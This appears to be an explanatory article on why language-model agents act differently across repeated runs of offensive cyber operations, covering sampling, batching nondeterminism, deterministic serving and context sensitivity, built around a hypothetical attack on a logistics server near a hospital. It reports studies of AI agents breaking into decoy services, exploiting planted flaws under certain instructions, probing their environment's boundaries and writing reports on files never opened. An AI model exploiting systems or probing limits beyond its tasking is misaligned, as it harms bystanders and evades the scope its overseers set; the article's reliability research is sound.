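# Run-to-run variability of language-model agents in offensive cyber operations

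## What does it mean for an agent to vary from run to run?

Run-to-run variability is the spread of actions and results when an AI agent attempts the same task several times. It now matters in practice for offensive cyber operations because language models can carry out much of an intrusion themselves, but not the same way each time. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, Netherlands Defence Academy, 2025) defines such operations as military operations, begun on an actor's own initiative, that manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy computers, networks, data or online identities for military advantage. A state planning one wants to know beforehand what will happen, and this is harder to predict when the agent acts differently on each attempt. How much harder depends on what differs between attempts.

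### Models, agents and runs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which token, a word or fragment of a word, comes next. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, then the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these rounds.

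A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, has software execute them, reads the results and chooses again. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead emphasizes planning and multi-step work with little or no human oversight, but this loop makes such work possible. The software around the model, called the harness, holds the model's instructions, runs the chosen actions and controls how much of the history the model sees at each turn.

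A harness can affect an agent's behavior a good deal. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a decoy machine with three deliberately weak services. Each run lasted at most 25 turns. On each turn, the model returned its reasoning, one command and a label for the phase of the attack, and the harness ran the command and returned the output. The harness also blocked certain dangerous commands and prompted the model to move on when it repeated itself. It cut the history of the three commercial models to roughly the last five exchanges, while the fourth model, which ran locally, kept its full history. Erdem treats the interventions as properties of the test harness, not of the models. For much the same reason, Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the harness and model together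 as the thing under test.

The tasking is the goal, limits and background information that the agent receives at the start. A run is one complete attempt at a tasking, and its trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's outputs and the environment's responses. Anthropic calls these a "trial" and a "transcript". A configuration is the exact combination of model version, settings, harness, tools and tasking. Two runs count as repetitions only if they have the same configuration.

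### The logistics-server case

Suppose an armed force wants to interrupt a military logistics server between 02:00 and 04:00, but must not disturb a hospital that uses the same hosting provider. The force gives an agent a tasking that names the server, the window and the hospital. Each run has a 0.6 probability of succeeding and a 0.02 probability of disturbing the hospital. Both figures are invented to make the arithmetic possible.

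The figures do not show how often a success and a disturbance occur in the same run. The probability of a clean success, with the server down and the hospital undisturbed, would be 0.58 if every disturbance came with a success and 0.60 if disturbances came only with failures. The figures also do not distinguish between two ways of doing harm, out-of-scope actions and collateral effects. An out-of-scope action is an action against a system or person that the tasking did not include, such as a login to a hospital machine. A collateral effect is an unintended effect on systems or people other than the target. It can occur without any out-of-scope action, for example when the agent acts only on the logistics server but overloads equipment that the hospital also depends on.

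Repeated runs raise the chance of at least one success, but also the chance of disturbing the hospital. If three runs were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds, written pass@3, would be 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936. The probability that all three succeed, written pass^3, would be 0.6³, or 0.216. The probability of disturbing the hospital at least once would rise from 2% to nearly 6%. Runs on a live network are probably not independent, since a failed first attempt may alert the defenders. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) raises that objection even for authorised security tests, because repeated runs may expose a test that should stay covert.

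### The contrast with fixed-logic malware

Most malicious software follows fixed logic, with every branch written in advance. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, checked for a particular Siemens control program and did not activate its payload on computers that lacked it. Anyone with the source code could have read that condition before release and, in principle, listed everything the worm was able to do. Such a list would have shown the limits of Stuxnet's behavior but not exactly what would happen in the field, where the worm spread to many machines far from Natanz.

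An agent has no such list. A language model consists of billions of numerical parameters, none of which specifies what to do when a login fails. The model generates its response after the login fails, and that response depends on all the text in front of the model at that moment. Reviewers can still read the tasking and the harness, and the harness may contain fixed logic of the old kind, such as a filter that blocks every action addressed to a machine outside an approved list. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, argue that enforcing scope requires such a filter, because a written instruction only changes what the model tends to propose and does not stop the harness from executing it. In the logistics-server case, the filter would stop a login to the hospital but would not stop a permitted action on the server from overloading shared equipment.

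Noumi and colleagues also offer a measure of how far a system is agentic and how far it is scripted. Let P be the sequence of actions that the system takes and O the sequence of things that it observes. They define

α = I(P; O) / H(P)

where H(P) is the uncertainty about the plan over many runs, and I(P; O) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows what the system observed. A pipeline that always runs the same scanners in the same order has no uncertainty in its plan, and α is then 0 by definition, however capable the model inside it. A system whose observations fully determine its plan scores 1. Malware with many pre-written branches would also score 1, though, if its findings settled its path, while an agent that draws some of its actions at random would score lower. So the measure captures responsiveness, and responsiveness is not what sets an agent apart from Stuxnet.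 With Stuxnet a person could read the response to each finding before the finding occurred.

### Nondeterminism, variability and unpredictability

A mechanism is nondeterministic if identical inputs can produce different outputs. A test for nondeterminism has to hold every input fixed, including every character of the text the model receives. Language models in ordinary use are generally nondeterministic, partly because software picks among the likely tokens at random.

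Variability is the spread of actions and results over repeated runs of one tasking, whatever the cause. Even a deterministic program will show it if the network changes between attempts. In Erdem's experiment, the results of the 100 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 varied for a reason outside the model. Sixty-one runs broke into all three services, and the other 39 fell short because Anthropic's servers ran out of capacity and the harness did not retry. An earlier draft of the study had recorded these interruptions as refusals by the model, and only a check of the full logs showed that the model had refused nothing.

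Unpredictability depends on what an observer knows. A deterministic program is unpredictable to someone who has never read it. Outcomes that vary can still be predictable in aggregate. A fair coin varies from toss to toss, but 1,000 tosses will give between about 470 and 530 heads about 95% of the time. Similarly, if the invented success rate of 0.6 were true, 100 runs against the logistics server would usually produce between 50 and 70 successes. But the commander gets only one run, and the rate gives only the probability that it will succeed.

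*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also separates consistency from predictability, but it defines predictability more narrowly, as how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs and always states 60% confidence would be well calibrated but quite inconsistent. The paper scores outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. The logistics-server agent would score 0.04.

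The same formula gives 0.92 for the hospital figure, close to perfect consistency, because the agent leaves the hospital alone in almost every run. A high consistency score does not mean that one disturbance in fifty runs is tolerable. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

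### Four levels at which runs can differ

Two runs can differ in their wording, individual actions, path through the network or final effect. A difference at one level may or may not carry over to the next.

Wording, the text an agent writes, including its reasoning and closing report, hardly ever repeats from run to run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any difference had to come from the models. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly, even where the agents had used the same tools in the same order.

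An individual action is one request to the harness, specifying which tool to use, on what, and with what details. Yagubyan scored the consistency of tool order and of request details separately, from 0 to 1. Order averaged 0.87 and details 0.69, although part of that gap comes from the scoring, since two runs that call different tools at a given step also score zero on details there. The half of the results with more consistent order was correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the other half. Differences in detail showed no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan calls them benign. In office work they mostly are, as when one run looks up "Alice" and another "alice". In an intrusion, the detail may be a machine's address, and changing a single digit can direct the attack at a hospital instead of a logistics server.

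A path is the sequence of stages by which the agent reaches its target. In Erdem's experiment GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, broke into all three services in 56 of its 100 runs, and no two of those 56 runs followed the same sequence of phases. This is the clearest case of different paths leading to the same recorded effect. The count exaggerates the differences somewhat, because one extra step is enough to make a sequence unique. *GraphACM* (2026) tries to fix this weakness of exact matching. Once two runs diverge, their later actions take place under different conditions, so comparing the tenth action in each may mean comparing choices made in quite different situations. The fix is to merge equivalent situations from all the runs into a single graph and compare only the actions that the agent took from the same situation.

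The final effect is the state in which a run leaves the target and everything around it. Whether two runs have the same effect depends on what the observer records. Erdem counted access to the three services as full success. GPT-4o-mini also read stolen credentials in 52 of its 100 runs, so at least eight of its 56 successful runs read them and at least four did not. Those runs received the same score even though the attacker learned different things. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* describes a more obvious difference, in which repeated runs of one prototype against one test network found different vulnerabilities.

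Runs can also match at every earlier level and differ only in their effects. Two runs might take identical actions against the logistics server but have different effects because the hospital's backup happened to be running on the shared equipment on one of the nights. What an agent says in a run does not establish the run's effect either. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying a flight is booked, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. An agent's report that the logistics server is down likewise needs to be checked against the state of the server.

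Time matters at all four levels. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency in time and cost as a separate category, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) suggests that agents with consistent trajectories will probably also use resources consistently. That is plausible on a test bench but less so on a network whose response times the attacker does not control, where a run can follow a familiar path and still fail because it misses a two-hour window.

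### From rehearsal to approval

States keep many of their procedures for such operations secret, and the procedures differ, but operators typically start by rehearsing the operation on a replica of the target network to find out whether the method works and what else it affects. Planners combine the results with intelligence about the real network to estimate the effects: how likely the server is to stop, when and for how long, and who else depends on it. A legal adviser checks the plan and the estimate against the applicable rules, which in an armed conflict include precautions for civilians. The commander then approves, changes or refuses the operation, and may attach limits. The commander's decision therefore relies on the planners' estimate, which in turn relies on the rehearsal. Fixed-logic malware is the same program in the operation as in the rehearsal, but rehearsing with an agent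 yields a set of trajectories, and the agent need not follow any of them again. Pouw and Pijpers, in the Lieber Institute article, observe that people generally remain involved during planning but that the quality of their oversight declines during target selection, execution and monitoring, which is when an agent makes most of its choices.

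## Why do two identical runs take different actions?

Two agents given the same task can act differently because of how servers run language models. The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's scores, and those scores can shift slightly with the number of other people using the server. Either effect may change only one token, but one token can change an action, and a run can contain many thousands of tokens.

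### From scores to a random choice

At each step the model calculates a score, also known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a likelier token, but scores can be negative and do not add up to 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidates. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

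Suppose an agent working against the logistics server has three candidate actions: examine the server further (score 2.0), try a login (1.5) or look at a neighbouring machine (0.5). The scores are invented. At temperature 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52, so the probabilities are about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. At temperature 0.3 the software first divides the scores by 0.3, which gives 6.67, 5.00 and 1.67. This widens the gaps between the scores, so the probabilities become about 0.84, 0.16 and 0.01.

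The software then makes a random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this as looking up a position on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, examining the server occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.55, the login 0.55 to 0.88, and the neighbouring machine the rest, so a draw of 0.60 selects the login. At temperature 0.3, the same draw would select examining the server, which now occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.84.

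The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and probabilities will choose the same tokens if they use the random numbers in the same order. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, provided someone fixes the seed and the probabilities stay the same.

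A model writes an action token by token, rather than scoring whole actions as in the example. The probability of the action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.98 each make an action with a probability of 0.82. Temperature also applies to each token separately, so the shift from 0.55 to 0.84 is exact only if a single token determines which of the three actions the agent takes. This is often nearly true, since the first token of a tool's name may determine which tool the agent uses.

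Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.85, the software in the example would keep the first two actions at temperature 1, rescale their probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38, and never choose the neighbouring machine. But an action that is very unlikely as a whole can consist of tokens that are each likely enough to be kept, so these cutoffs can't be relied on to keep an agent in scope.

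### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, but it can make a model repeat itself. On ordinary servers, identical requests can still produce different outputs because the scores themselves change between requests.

The difference between two identical runs starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order in which numbers are added. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September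 2025, describes a more extreme case in which eight numbers that sum to exactly zero were shuffled and added 10,000 times, giving 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times, and every result matched to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation for the changing order of addition, that a GPU's many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. Kernels, the small programs that do such calculations on a GPU, can be written so that the finishing order decides the order of addition, but the calculation that takes a model from text to scores does not need kernels of that sort. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of GPU kernels written by language models, describes them slightly more cautiously, as uncommon.

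The order changes because of batching. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many people are using the server. *God Does Not Play Dice* gives an example of code in which the batch size sets the number of parts each sum is split into.

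Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, which means that a model's computation for one request can depend on the other requests processed with it. The server is still deterministic in a narrow sense, since the same complete set of requests, processed in the same way, would give the same results. But each user controls only one request in the set, so a user can send identical inputs and get different outputs.

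Most of these shifts do not change the text. If further examination scores 2.0 and the login 1.5, a tiny rounding difference will not reverse their order. It can reverse the order when the top two candidates are almost tied, which will almost certainly happen at some point over thousands of tokens.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab also measured this effect by sending the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large Alibaba model, at temperature 0. The request was to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

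All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while the other eight gave "New York City". This split accounts for very little of the variety, nearly all of which arose later in the text. If the answers had split only there, two picked at random would have matched 98% of the time. They actually matched at most about 8% of the time, since no answer appeared more than 78 times.

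The company then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences in the first test, although it comes from one model answering one prompt without using tools.

Making the output repeatable slowed the server. In a separate test with a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, one GPU generated 1,000 sequences of 90 to 110 tokens. This took 26 seconds with standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A version with an improved kernel for attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens, took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab attributed much of the slowdown to not having tried hard to optimize its kernels.

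### Deterministic serving since 2025

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from 2025, confirms that changing the batch size can significantly change a model's responses even under greedy decoding, and reports that changing the number of GPUs or the GPU version can do the same. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering. If a force rehearses on one type of GPU and operates on another, its agent could therefore take different actions at temperature 0, even if no other user shares either machine.

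Other users' requests also affect some models more directly. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and in some designs each sub-network can take only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a token's route can then depend on which other requests the server is processing. A different route changes the calculation itself, not just the rounding. Not every mixture-of-experts model has this problem. Qwen3-235B, for example, gave the same answer 1,000 times when run with batch-invariant kernels.

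vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, have added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built theirs on the Thinking Machines kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they reduced the overhead to about 34%, from 61.5% in the original version. The 61.5% figure matches the rise from 26 to 42 seconds.

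How much deterministic mode slows a server depends heavily on what else the server is doing. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second across a range of workloads. A single deterministic request also slows the rest of its batch. With 11 ordinary requests running together, the server generated 931 tokens per second, but this fell to 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer. At 12 requests per second, the median request took 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode and 2.15 seconds otherwise, and the gap widened under heavier load. An agent has to wait for the model at every turn, so these delays would add up over a run with a fixed time window.

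Gond and colleagues propose a method that slows the server less. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recalculates them in blocks of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If the recalculation gives a different token, the server discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected text. Requests that do not need to be repeatable skip the check. With one deterministic request among the 11, the server generated 911 tokens per second, only slightly below full speed.

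Deterministic modes can also support random sampling. In an ordinary batch, a request's random numbers may depend on the other requests in it, so a seed alone is not enough to reproduce a sample. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang instead derives each request's random numbers from its own seed, so the same input and seed always give the same sample. An agent can then run at temperature 0.3 and still repeat its choices, as long as the scores stay the same.

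How well the scores stay the same is the subject of Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*. They compared the scores that a model produced for the same text when the server handled it in different ways, and counted a match only if every score agreed to the last bit. Besides batch size, they varied three things:

- whether the server read a long prompt in one piece or several;
- whether it calculated the scores while writing a text or while reading the same text afterwards;
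- whether it reused stored results from an earlier request or calculated them again.

These variations matter particularly for agents because an agent sends its growing history back to the model at every turn. The server may have kept its results from the previous turn or deleted them to free memory, and this can depend on other users' demand.

With Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, vLLM's deterministic mode and one of the two versions of SGLang's passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, all four deterministic configurations failed some comparisons of every kind. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons of batch size and in none of the 90 comparisons of prompts read in pieces. A setting labelled deterministic may therefore work for one model and not for another. These rates don't measure how often an agent would act differently, because the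 prompts were random tokens, with lengths chosen to expose problems, and a mismatch in the last bit of a score usually leaves the choice of token unchanged.

Qin and colleagues also built a server, Vosti, and proved that none of these variations affects its scores, given some assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons over seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but was slower than either program's standard mode. The proof covers a fixed model on fixed hardware and software. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models.

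A force that rents access to a commercial model has much less control. It can set the temperature, and perhaps a seed, but it does not choose the batch, the hardware or the provider's software updates. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes sending thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's commercial service. The outputs still diverged, though rarely and at only a few token positions.

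### How one token changes a run

Rare differences can have large effects because a model builds on its own output. Gond and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a server receiving six requests per second, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again. This doesn't show how far the meanings diverged, because the comparison went position by position, and one extra word would put every later word out of step even if the meaning stayed the same.

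The chance that two runs differ grows with the length of the text. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 500-token answer would have a 5% chance of containing a change, and an agent that writes 20,000 tokens in a run would have an 86% chance. Reasoning models write more before each action, so they have more chances to diverge.

Hydari and Iqbal explain that a changed token can change an agent's action, which can return a different result. In one of their examples, an agent queries a database for "active" records in one run and for "active" or "pending" records in another. The queries differ by a few tokens, but they can return different records, and every later step depends on those records.

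In the logistics-server case, one run might try the login while another continues to examine the server. If the login fails and locks the account, the first run has lost an option that the second still has. From then on, the two agents face different situations and may act differently even if all further random draws are the same. The runs may converge again, since the second agent may try the same login one step later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that runs of software-writing agents typically diverge within the first 1% of their tokens, and that setting the temperature to 0 delays the divergence but does not prevent it.

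Changes in the input, such as a different timestamp or a slower network reply, add to these effects and can make two runs diverge even when the model's computation is perfectly repeatable.

### The chance that two runs agree throughout

Noumi and colleagues took up this question after two customers of their penetration-testing product independently complained that repeated scans of unchanged code had found different numbers of problems. The cause was ordinary sampling. They show that two sampled runs agree on every decision with probability at most κ^L, where L is the number of sampled decisions in a run and κ is the largest probability that any one of them comes out the same in both runs.

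Two independent runs both choose an action of softmax probability p with probability p², so κ, the chance that they make the same choice, is the sum of the squares over the three candidate actions. At temperature 0.3, κ is 0.836² + 0.158² + 0.006², or about 0.72. If a run consists of 20 such decisions, the probability that two runs agree on all of them is κ²⁰, which is about 0.16%, or one pair of runs in 630. On average, the first disagreement would come between the third and fourth decisions.

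| Temperature | Two runs agree on one decision | Two runs agree on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.000003% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 77% |

Lowering the temperature makes runs more alike because it raises κ as Noumi and colleagues define it, although they write that it reduces κ a little. In this example, it is also much more effective than taking decisions away from the model, which reduces L. Halving the number of decisions at temperature 0.3 would raise the chance of full agreement to 4%, whereas lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises it to 77%. Noumi and colleagues consider lowering the temperature much less effective than removing decisions, which makes more sense when the best candidates are nearly tied. With two actions scored 2.00 and 1.95, two runs would agree on a decision only 53% of the time even at temperature 0.1.

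The table gives exact figures only because all 20 decisions have the same probabilities. In a real run, some decisions are almost certain and others are close to coin tosses. Since κ is the largest of the agreement probabilities, a single near-certain decision can push the limit far above the true probability. If two runs agree 99% of the time on one decision and half the time on each of the other 19, the limit is 82%, but the probability that they agree on all 20 is about two in a million. The calculation also assumes that both runs receive the same results as long as they act alike, which may not hold on a live network.

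The limit also doesn't apply to effects, because different decisions can lead to the same effect, as they did in Erdem's experiment. Noumi and colleagues therefore suggest comparing two runs by dividing the number of findings they share by the number of distinct findings across both. If one run finds weaknesses A, B and C and the other finds B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5, even if the agents had no steps in common.

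Two runs can reach the same result far more often than they follow the same steps. If each run against the logistics server succeeds with the invented probability of 0.6, two independent runs will both succeed 36% of the time and both fail 16% of the time, so their results will match 52% of the time. Both will leave the hospital undisturbed 96% of the time. But with 20 decisions at temperature 0.3, they will follow the same steps only 0.16% of the time.

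## How do small changes in context change an agent's choices?

An agent's context is all the text the model receives before it chooses an action, including the tasking, the results so far and anything else the harness adds. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool results can lead an agent to take a different sequence of actions, even under deterministic decoding. In an operation, some of this text always differs from the rehearsal. The date has changed, for example, or a scan lists the same machines in another order.

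Rounding shifts the model's scores by tiny amounts, but a change in the text can shift them much more. In the earlier example, the model gave a score of 2.0 to examining the logistics server further and 1.5 to a login. If one extra line in a scan result raises the login's score to 2.1, the probability of a login rises from 0.33 to 0.47 at temperature 1, and from 0 to 1 at temperature 0. A low temperature makes runs with the same context more alike, but it can also turn a small change in context into a different choice.

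### The wording of the tasking

Older language models could be very sensitive to wording and layout. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* describes an experiment in which the results of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, varied by 40% depending on whether it received background information as plain text, Markdown, JSON or YAML.

Much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from how researchers scored the answers, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings of the instructions, using greedy decoding to exclude random sampling. One common scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would write. By this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with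 a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also ties part of the effect to scoring by probability. Scoring each answer by its best paraphrase narrowed the gap between English and Spanish results.

A stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the wording, and this share was 48% on the hardest set of science questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has minimal impact, which is reasonable for comparing models. But a force gives its agent a single tasking in a single wording,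 and that tasking may be one that is sensitive to wording. An average can also hide opposite effects. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), changing the grammatical voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

Newer models may be steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices when 262 questions were reworded. Two models had checked that each rewrite kept the question's meaning. This result is also an average, so opposite changes on different questions could have cancelled out.

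When a language model acts as the judge, the wording of its own instructions may also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 judging prompts by six features, including length and the role given to the judge. None of the six features explained agreement between judging models better than a random grouping of the prompts did. Testers therefore can't easily pick a dependable wording by its style.

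### Rewording an agent's instructions

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most research on wording has used tasks with a single answer. An agent that misreads an instruction, however, can carry the mistake into its later actions. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) measured how far such effects spread by giving ten models about 11,150 variants of 1,530 mathematics and research questions. Some variants changed the words, through paraphrase or synonyms, while others changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, altering the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. With edits of similar size, changes to the words altered the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than changes to the presentation.

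That figure is probably too high as a general estimate. On a model that Zhang and Guo held out of the main experiment, the gap was only about one point on the tasks where they expected it. With a second model as judge, the gap was in the same direction in just 20 of the 36 combinations checked. A very small model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have lost part of the meaning even though another model screened them.

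Zhang and Guo found that, in 1,800 runs of the held-out model, rewording the input usually left the first action unchanged, but the reasoning drifted from the original starting at the second step. Yagubyan found that when runs with identical inputs diverged, 60% first did so in the first two steps, and suggested checking those steps against a reference run. If Zhang and Guo's pattern holds for offensive agents, checking only the first action would miss much of the effect of rewording their instructions.

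Wording can affect how much an agent's actions vary between runs, as well as what it typically does. In Yagubyan's experiment, deliberately vague requests lowered the consistency of request details from 0.72 to 0.52, and of tool order from 0.89 to 0.79. Only four of the 19 tasks were vague, but the drop in the consistency of request details was larger than the differences between models.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) reports 80 runs in which two models worked under reworded versions of instructions that gave them freedom or no goal. Each model kept its general type of outcome, with one still producing files and the other still mostly rereading them. But one model's attempts to probe the boundaries of its environment fell from about three turns per run to almost none. Someone who tested only one wording could have predicted that model's main behaviour correctly and still misjudged how often it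 probes boundaries.

Most changes of wording may still have little effect on whether an agent attacks. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) ran about 10,000 trials on seven models, using 37 versions of the instructions in environments with planted security flaws. Nine of the twelve kinds of wording led to no detectable exploitation, and one kind, which reframed the goal, reliably led to it. GPT-4.1 exploited no flaws in 1,850 trials. But each combination of model and wording had only 50 trials, and an agent that exploits nothing in 50 trials could still have a true exploitation rate of nearly 7%. If a wording gave an agent the hypothetical 2% chance of disturbing the hospital, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no disturbance in 50 runs.

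The effect of one wording change can also depend on another. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes an experiment that separately varied the system prompt, which sets the model's general role, and the user prompt, which gives the task. Each was either neutral or focused on security. The table gives recall, the share of relevant cases found, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| System prompt | Neutral user prompt | Security-focused user prompt |
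|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-focused | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The security-focused user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points with one system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points with the other, so its average effect was only 0.9 points. Testing it with only one system prompt would therefore have given the wrong answer for the other.

There is little evidence on offensive agents, and Erdem deliberately kept the wording fixed. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that an agent succeeded in 49 of 360 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the agent must find hidden text, but in only 35 after an added instruction told it not to rely on prior knowledge of the challenge. The instruction changed the task as well as the wording, and the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent that performed about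 equally well with 4,147 lines of context and with 55. Its harness allowed only actions that matched a fixed format, which may have helped keep its performance steady. The test used only 15 challenges, so it could have missed a considerable difference.

### Tool results and the state of the target

Suppose a harness starts two scans at once and adds each result to the history as it arrives. If the network is slow during one run, the results may arrive in the opposite order, giving the model a different text with the same facts. A slow reply can also exceed a time limit, so that the model receives an error instead of the list of machines it received in rehearsal.

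*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports tests on a practice network that was restored to the same saved state between runs, with the temperature set to 0. The runs still varied, which dos Santos attributes to network timing, the order in which tools ran and the lifetimes of login tickets (temporary credentials that expire). These causes are plausible, but dos Santos did not measure them separately. Some of the variation may also have come from the servers that ran the models, because temperature 0 would not have removed the effects of batching.

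The target's state can change for ordinary reasons, such as an administrator changing a password or installing an update. The agent can also change it. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* notes that a failed attack can lock accounts or crash servers. The force can undo this on a test bench by restoring a saved copy, but it can't do so on the real network, so a second attempt against the logistics server starts from whatever state the first one left behind.

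### History the model no longer sees

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the agent's history outgrows the window, the harness has to drop or summarise some of it. Noumi and colleagues came across this problem when a long security scan produced a report that contradicted earlier evidence and described files the agent had never opened. The agent's early findings had dropped out of the window, and the model had no sign that anything was missing.

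Noumi and colleagues model a run as a series of phases, in which phase j adds δ_j tokens. The window holds W tokens, of which a fixed prefix of instructions and tool descriptions takes up w₀. If the oldest text goes first, the share of phases whose record is still available at phase n is

Φ_n = (1/n) × |{ i ≤ n : δ_i + … + δ_n ≤ W − w₀ }|

A 200,000-token window with a 12,000-token prefix leaves 188,000 tokens. At 28,000 tokens per phase, 6.7 phases fit, so the seventh phase pushes out the record of the first. By the tenth phase the model can see 60% of the phases so far, and by the twentieth 30%. A one-million-token window would hold 35 phases of the same size.

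These figures are predictions from a model, not measurements. They assume that the harness keeps each phase's full record until it no longer fits in the context window. Noumi and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic, if anything, because studies suggest that language models start to fail to use information well before it leaves the window.

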